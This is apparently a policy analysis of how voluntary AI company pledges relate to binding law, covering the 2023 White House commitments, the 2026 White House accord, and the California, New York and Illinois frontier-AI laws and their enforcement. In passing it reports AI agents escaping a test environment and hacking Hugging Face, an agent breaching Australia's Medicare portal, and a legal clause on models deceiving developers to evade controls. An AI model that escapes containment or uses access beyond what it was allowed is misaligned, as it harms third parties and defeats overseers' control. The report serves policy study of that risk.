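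One reason for this is that few organisations would assess frontier models if a single mistake could cost them billions of dollars. The bill gives assessors another reason to be careful. The government must revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether officials are willing to revoke licences.

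Codes of practice can have a similar effect. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models can rely on an approved code to show that they meet their legal duties, until formal technical standards replace it. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. A code saves work for companies and the Commission, and officials can revise it faster than legislators can amend a law. But a company that follows the code has little legal reason to do more, and if companies have helped to write a code that demands little, the law becomes easy to satisfy.

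The July FRONTIER text uses industry practice more loosely. Each developer has to explain in its safety framework how it incorporates widely accepted approaches, including the industry's own, and an auditor checks each year whether the developer has followed the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus in favour of safety frameworks, so developers would have plenty of existing practice to copy. Anything more demanding would have to come from the federal minimum requirements.

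### Clauses that leave room for stronger rules

An expiry date on preemption changes which side has to win the next vote. Opponents of a permanent bar on state laws usually need 60 Senate votes to remove it, whereas supporters of a bar that lapses after three years need 60 to keep it. The difference is large because neither party can easily reach 60. An expiry date on the federal duties, by contrast, would let companies escape them if Congress did nothing.

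The 1969 expiry date in the first cigarette act forced Congress to return to advertising just as regulators and California were threatening to act, and within two years cigarette commercials were off radio and television. But it also gave the tobacco industry a chance to bargain, and the second act left states with less power than they had before it.

Mandatory reviews can help if the reviewer has the power to tighten the rules, as the members of the ozone treaty did. The July FRONTIER text would make the Commerce Department review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and update them where necessary, so officials could make them stricter without a new law.

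The same bill would require officials to review, every two years, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the act covers. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but they could only raise the thresholds, which would narrow the act's reach. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could pose the same risk as one the act already covered. Officials could record that in their review, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

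## AI companies' pledges and the laws that did or did not follow

Unlike a clause that bars state laws, a company's pledge leaves legislatures free to act, so it can displace a law only by making politicians less willing to pass one. AI companies have made several rounds of pledges since 2023. Whether they kept those pledges is a separate question from whether the pledges made a law more or less likely. Legislators might see no need for a law if companies keep a modest pledge, and might feel they must pass one if companies openly break it.

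### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed on that September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company look for dangers in their models, to share what they learned about risks, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The other promises concerned outside reports of security flaws, ways to identify AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

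The companies presented the commitments as temporary, saying they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight promises, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

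The 16 companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. They averaged 17%, or about 8 of a combined 48 points across three indicators. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Some of those zeros are harsh. Several signatories mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them, and any company has good reason not to publish how it protects its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to disclose anything. A zero therefore means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The scores can also be too generous, because a company earned the point even if it was already doing what it promised, as was often the case in England's Responsibility Deal.

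The White House created no way to monitor the companies' commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that in future each company publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did and whether it would have done it anyway. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so they did not apply to new models from a company that stayed slightly behind its best rival. The September version used the company's own best model as the benchmark instead.

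In October 2023, soon after the pledge, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His staff were already preparing the order when the companies signed, so the pledge did not delay it, but there is little sign that the pledge produced it either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the commitments, a stopgap that the order was meant to replace, remained in place. Congress passed no law on frontier AI in those years, but no such bill had come close enough to passing for the pledge to have stopped it.

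### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

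Compliance was mixed. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and published the final version in August 2025. That same month, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report.

Lawmakers then put only some of the companies' promises into law. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to publish a safety framework, but neither includes the promise not to build a model whose risks the company can't control. As Karnofsky's account would predict, lawmakers adopted the promise that was already common practice. By 2025 a dozen companies were publishing frameworks, and none had stopped developing a model because it had crossed a published limit.

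The harder promise has also been less durable inside the companies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause, which had been at the centre of the 2023 dispute and had lasted about two and a half years.

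Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy. Tests of dangerous capabilities had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could neither rule out a danger nor prove it to others. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest protections in the old policy were very hard for a company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

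Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told the magazine that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a model that reached a certain capability could trigger a halt. Without that threshold, the danger might grow slowly without anyone ever raising the alarm.

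Critics feared that the pledge would prevent a law, as they often do with voluntary measures. Anthropic's second and third reasons imply instead that the lack of a law helped to end the pledge, since a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that are not required to stop. This account also suits a company with a commercial interest in continuing. Whether or not it is accurate, a legislator who treated the 2023 promise as lasting protection would have been mistaken, and SB 53, which was already in force, did nothing to keep the promise in place.

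Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, includes companies' commitments in a comparison of six forms of AI governance because he considers them the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. If he is right, a company can change its policy without a legislative vote, and that change can matter as much as an amendment to a law.

### The June 2026 order on sharing models

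In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order suggesting that AI companies share their latest models with the government for a 30-day review before public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's testing body, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The order unsettled talks in Congress, at least for a few days. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether anything could pass that year, she answered, "It's June", and added that before the order "we were willing to talk". Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked for a few days to put everything back together.

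Cantwell's remark comes closest to direct testimony that a voluntary measure set back a law. But she first cited the calendar, and many Democrats already preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they hoped to have more control over the legislation. She also did not say that the order had made a law unnecessary. Trump had signed it in private and without notice, while his administration was divided over AI, so legislators no longer knew what he would accept. A binding order issued in the same way might have disrupted the talks just as much.

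Representative Ted Lieu said that the order was not enough and that states would have to act until Congress did. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill the same week as the order. AI companies stepped up their lobbying, partly because the order had done nothing about state laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI spent the day after the order on Capitol Hill promoting a blueprint that included mandatory review of models, which was stronger than what the president had requested.

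In August the White House called in the leading developers to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government did not publish those rules, so outsiders cannot score companies' compliance with them the way Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments.

### The White House accord of September 2026

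Pressure for a law rose sharply over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into another company during a security test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development of AI, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

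Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
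3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies added that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

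Critics focused on how little the pact's wording would bind the companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former member of the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The writer notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and says that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The pact later says that each company is "committed to doing this", which is firmer but leaves open what would count as doing it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

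The accord's structure also has a gap. Rost borrows three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The accord gives all three powers to a board committee, which is part of the company and whose members owe their duties to shareholders. Nobody has to send the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

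The layers could still help. A team with the authority to check a company's controls might have caught the kind of mistake that let models under test reach real systems on the internet that summer. In the decision rule, the accord's direct benefit (*w*) is probably above zero but well below that of mandatory testing.

### What happened in Congress the same day

While the executives were at the White House on 29 September, Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Under that procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, so the bill did not pass.

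Outside the White House, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles". According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but did not commit to writing a bill.

Warner said he had pared his bill down as far as possible, yet its terms for companies were much more demanding than the accord's. Cruz was negotiating a third option with Republican Senator John Thune, the majority leader, and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes what they were considering two weeks earlier.

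| | White House accord | Warner's bill | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | The companies, which will meet to agree standards | A board in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, who could demand proof of reasonable precautions; courts might rule on blocked releases |
| Who checks the models | An auditor hired by the company | The board, with access at least 45 days before release | Government auditors, if the secretary sent them |
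| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards | A legal duty of care |

Warner's bill would also have required companies to report an incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

### Did the accord displace a law?

The case that the pledges displaced legislation rests on their timing and on Speaker Johnson's words. The companies made their promises when Congress was under more pressure to regulate AI than ever before, and Johnson talked about the promises instead of a bill. German industry made its 1995 climate declaration at a similar moment, when the government was threatening a tax. Nearly all the leading American developers also joined the AI accord, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action reduced support for a law most when participation was that broad.

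But Johnson had been making the same argument before the accord existed. On 13 September he said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and two days later he called on the companies to regulate themselves, as WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. On 16 September Republican Senator Rand Paul blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's bill to require companies to build an emergency shutdown into advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

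By then Congress had almost run out of time as well. The House was about to leave until after the elections, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the elections "essentially shut". Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz and Klobuchar's negotiations were at a standstill.

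Cruz's objection is therefore weak evidence that the accord killed Warner's bill. He made it before the White House released the accord's text, although he presumably knew about the meeting. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. These reasons were not new, so he probably did not invent them for the occasion. His own talks had already involved the courts and a bar on some state laws, and The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) shows him leading the campaign for the ten-year moratorium more than a year before the accord.

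The simplest explanation for why there was an accord that day but no bill is that Republican leaders opposed a law.

This case also only loosely fits the usual account of forestalling, in which companies regulate themselves to head off a law they fear. WYSO reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported independent assessment of AI developers. Trump mocked the industry's appeals, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The politicians were at least as keen on self-regulation as the companies. However, a company can call for regulation in general and still be relieved when none arrives, and Nvidia and Meta had not joined the September calls for a slowdown.

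The accord does not seem to have satisfied people who already wanted a law. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would really regulate themselves. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release in an article published that day. Two days later Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). That weekend Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). All three frontier AI bills in Congress by early December went further than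 the accord.

Republican Senator Thom Tillis saw the accord as "getting the process started". He imagined that the industry would work out which rules it could accept, that some form of certification might follow, and that state legislatures would learn from the result. The sentence about codifying the steps "over time" also suggests that voluntary steps could become law, as company safety frameworks did in California and New York once enough companies had them. But a law developed this way would consist of internal teams, hired auditors and board committees, and would not include the power to stop a release.

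Before the elections, the accord had almost nothing to displace. Its effect on the next Congress could be larger. Suppose that a testing law worth 100 has a 20% chance of passing in 2027 and that the accord is worth 1. Under the decision rule, the accord does net harm if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. The chance could fall that much if a few Republican senators who would have voted for testing say instead that the companies should have time to carry out their promises, or if the accord makes a presidential veto easy to defend when it otherwise would not be. Neither has happened yet. The accord could also raise the chance by making auditing seem normal, and an equally small rise would matter as much.

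### Enforcement and the December deadlines

*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The accord provides for none, but the FTC might impose some. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, and the FTC has long treated false public promises as deception. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* says that under Trump the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursues companies for false statements about those products.

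A company would be taking a legal risk if it announced an independent audit and never had one, but probably not if it hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement accurately. This kind of enforcement punishes lying, so it gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely.

The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The firm also notes that Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. That concern may well lead him both to enforce existing law vigorously and to oppose new law.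 Opponents of new law could then cite a successful case to argue that Congress doesn't need to act.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, and the White House announced the first dates. Each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

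These dates answer part of the complaint about vague wording, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord has also had more follow-up in two months than the 2023 commitments had in two years. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. A company could meet every December deadline with a signed contract, a staff list and a published timetable. Whether the accord makes any model safer depends on what the auditors examine and how companies respond to any problems they find.

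### Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia

Outside the United States, three governments introduced voluntary standards while promising laws to follow.

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. In September 2023, it published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, to apply until the act came into force. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished bill. The code did not cause the bill to fail, but it may have made the loss easier to accept because Canada still had something in place. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said that he would not simply revive the old bill and that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

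In Britain, several companies voluntarily agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let government testers examine their models before release. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the existing voluntary agreements legally binding, so the pledges were meant to serve as the basis for the law.

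The government had still not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. British newspapers gave two main reasons for the delay: ministers did not want to fall out with the new Trump administration, and they had decided to replace the short bill on powerful models with a comprehensive one that would also deal with copyright. The second reason complicates the case against partial measures, because ministers gave up a narrow bill that might have passed for a broader one that did not exist yet. The testing arrangement continued, so ministers could wait without appearing to neglect safety, but there is no good evidence that they would have moved faster without it.

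Australia planned the move from voluntary standards to law most deliberately. In September 2024 the government published ten voluntary guardrails for companies that develop or use AI, and proposed ten compulsory ones for high-risk settings. Nine were the same in both lists, so companies could prepare for the proposed law by following the voluntary standard. The tenth compulsory guardrail would have required companies to have their compliance assessed.

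The Australian government dropped its proposed mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and said it would rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. The minister behind the proposal had lost his post after the election that May. In August, the government's economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, had recommended pausing mandatory guardrails while officials looked for gaps in existing law. Worries about productivity explain the decision better than satisfaction with voluntary compliance does, because the government made it before Australian companies had shown that the voluntary guardrails worked.

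All three governments became less keen on AI laws in 2025, after Trump returned to office and began pressing other countries not to regulate American technology companies. The voluntary standards differed a good deal between the three countries, so it is hard to blame the standards for a change that happened in all three at about the same time. It is equally hard to credit the standards with bringing a law closer.

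In an accident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was considering tougher rules again, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If officials return to the 2024 proposal, much of the drafting is already done, including a list of duties that companies have had two years to try out.

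## Limited AI laws, their enforcement and what followed

Three American states have already reused one another's drafts, and Australian officials may yet reuse their own. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk between September 2025 and July 2026, and these laws share much of their wording. All three require less than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

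### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely before they started training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required an outside audit every year from 2026. The attorney general could have held a company liable if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

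Legislators had already weakened this bill. An early draft would have required developers to determine, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities. Legislators dropped that duty, along with the ones Marcus regretted losing, and replaced the planned enforcement agency with only a small oversight board.

The governor used a version of the false-assurance argument to help justify the veto. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and he wanted a law based more firmly on evidence. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

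A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has the same gap. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous specialised model escapes it, as it would have escaped SB 1047. False security was therefore probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. His demand for evidence fits the outcome better, since after the veto he asked a group of experts for a report, which SB 53's preamble cites.

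The legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered. Unlike the members of the ozone treaty, the department can't make the change itself.

SB 53 makes large developers explain any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but it sets no minimum standard for the frameworks themselves. California also gave up the requirement, proposed in SB 1047, that developers be able to shut a model down. In 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require only that they disclose whether they could, and the enacted law doesn't mention shutdowns.

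### Whether the state laws grew stronger

| Text | Publication | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Bar on releasing unreasonably risky models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Redacted safety protocol | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | For violations causing harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | Yes |
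| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Redacted safety protocol | 72 hours | Removed; accounts differ on when | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE, as amended in March 2026 | As in California, but "in detail" | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
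| Illinois law, signed July 2026 | As in California, plus audit results | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The enacted laws grew stronger, but none was as strong as the bills that came before them. The two texts that would have let a state stop a dangerous release never took effect. The penalties are also small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53.

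New York's experience comes closest to showing a weak law displacing a stronger one. Its legislature passed RAISE three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a text modelled largely on California's. Legislators at first refused this weakening, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), then won some concessions before she signed the bill in December. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that the resulting law had a narrower scope and lower penalties. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

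SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made alternative that she could justify as keeping state laws consistent. But AI developers were lobbying her hard, and without that alternative she might have vetoed RAISE. In that case, the stronger version would have failed anyway, and California's law allowed a weaker one to survive.

New York still went further than California in some respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a new state office, funded by large developers, and officials' power to write further rules on reporting and publication. Officials could therefore make RAISE stricter without new legislation, though only by requiring more disclosure.

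Illinois then added an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the law as the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers. A late version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depended on the findings. It also required the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

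SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill had both already included an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York dropped its version during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, whereas MultiState dates the removal to an earlier amendment. The provision failed in two states before becoming law in a third, so rejected strong bills can also be stepping stones to later laws.

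The Illinois audit tests whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. NYU's researchers point out that some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that a company had broken such a promise. The audit may push companies to write clearer promises, or it may encourage vague ones, as the FTC's rule against deception does.

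As of December 2026, only SB 53, the weakest of the three laws, is in force. RAISE takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties in Illinois start a year later.

### How far later drafters copied

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's SB 53 almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the legislature's 2025 text and adopts California's definitions, including the threshold for a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also copies California's list of ten topics that a safety framework must cover, in the same order. Illinois took the same definitions and list, then added New York's reporting deadline and higher penalty for repeated violations. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law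 establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says lawmakers modelled the Illinois law on the other two.

This is strong evidence that SB 53 shaped the content of the later laws, but weaker evidence that it caused them, since New York's legislature had passed its own bill first.

Drafters who copy SB 53 also copy its mistakes. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack triggered no disclosure rule. The text of SB 53 helps explain why. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The one exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a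 test designed to provoke it. The law also requires public reports on a model only when the company releases it.

New York and Illinois have the same definition. A similar attack in 2028 could go unreported under all three laws, even though two of the legislatures had time to notice the problem. Illinois sent its bill to the governor less than a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

### OpenAI's proposal to Congress

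If state laws are a stepping stone to a federal one, they should change what companies will accept from Congress. OpenAI's position did change. In 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures and offered to share data voluntarily in return, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that summer that a company following looser federal or international guidelines should be exempt from California's rules.

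On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published the blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology later commented on. OpenAI describes the requirements of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois bill as a "foundation" for federal law and "not its endpoint". Under its plan, Congress would require safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits nationwide, and the most capable models would undergo a federal evaluation before public release. Congress would then bar states from regulating the same risks.

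OpenAI wanted preemption in both years, but it offered much more in return in 2026, probably partly because of the state laws. Once a company has to obey rules in California, New York and Illinois, a federal version of those rules adds little burden, and a single set of rules becomes more valuable to it.

However, the proposal is much weaker than the safeguards now before Congress. The federal evaluator, CAISI, could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

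OpenAI was also less enthusiastic about states building on these laws themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California for the disclosure framework, New York for showing that other states could adopt it, and Illinois for independent verification. But he urged other states to pass matching laws and warned of "policy creep" if they added to them. A fourth state that followed this advice would copy Illinois, so the laws would spread but not get stronger until Congress acted.

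### Whether incidents explain the sequence

Frightening developments in AI might have produced all of this even without the earlier laws. Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He saw the change most clearly in the Trump administration, which had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months.

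The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the dates, because California and New York enacted their laws before Mythos, and Illinois enacted its law before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's blueprint, the Illinois vote and the federal bills all came after April, so alarm about Mythos could have contributed to each.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. It is hard to imagine OpenAI asking for this without the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the request a surprising reversal, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, ties it to the company's own failures.

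Even so, SB 53 affected how OpenAI responded. The attack exposed a specific gap in the law, and OpenAI could propose an amendment within weeks. Without SB 53, OpenAI could still have made a similar proposal, but California would first have had to decide which companies to cover, who would receive the reports and how to punish violations. Incidents seem to explain much of the timing of these measures, while earlier laws seem to explain much of their content.

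The same incidents also led the sponsors of the state laws to seek further action. After reports on the attack, Senator Scott Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in calling on frontier developers to agree on a framework for pacing their work, according to Wiener's office. The three legislators clearly did not think their laws had taken care of AI. However, as sponsors they are the people least likely to think so, and they asked for another voluntary commitment.

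### Enforcement of SB 53

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

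The dispute shows both the value and the weakness of a law that makes companies keep their own promises. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little beyond bad publicity. Now it could face a fine, and outsiders can check its conduct against a published text. But if a promise is unclear, the company can argue for the less demanding interpretation.

The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was meanwhile hiring experts for an AI oversight programme. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the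 suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

News reports of the suit mention public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, so a violation of SB 53 could still be part of the case. By early December, no penalty under SB 53 had been reported.

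The remedies Bonta wants go beyond anything in SB 53. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the company would have to secure its test environments and monitor its models. SB 53 only requires OpenAI to describe its approach to these matters and follow it.

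Bonta could use the older laws because SB 53 has no safe harbour and leaves a company's other legal duties in place. The suit may still fail, since courts have rarely considered whether careless testing of an AI model is a public nuisance.

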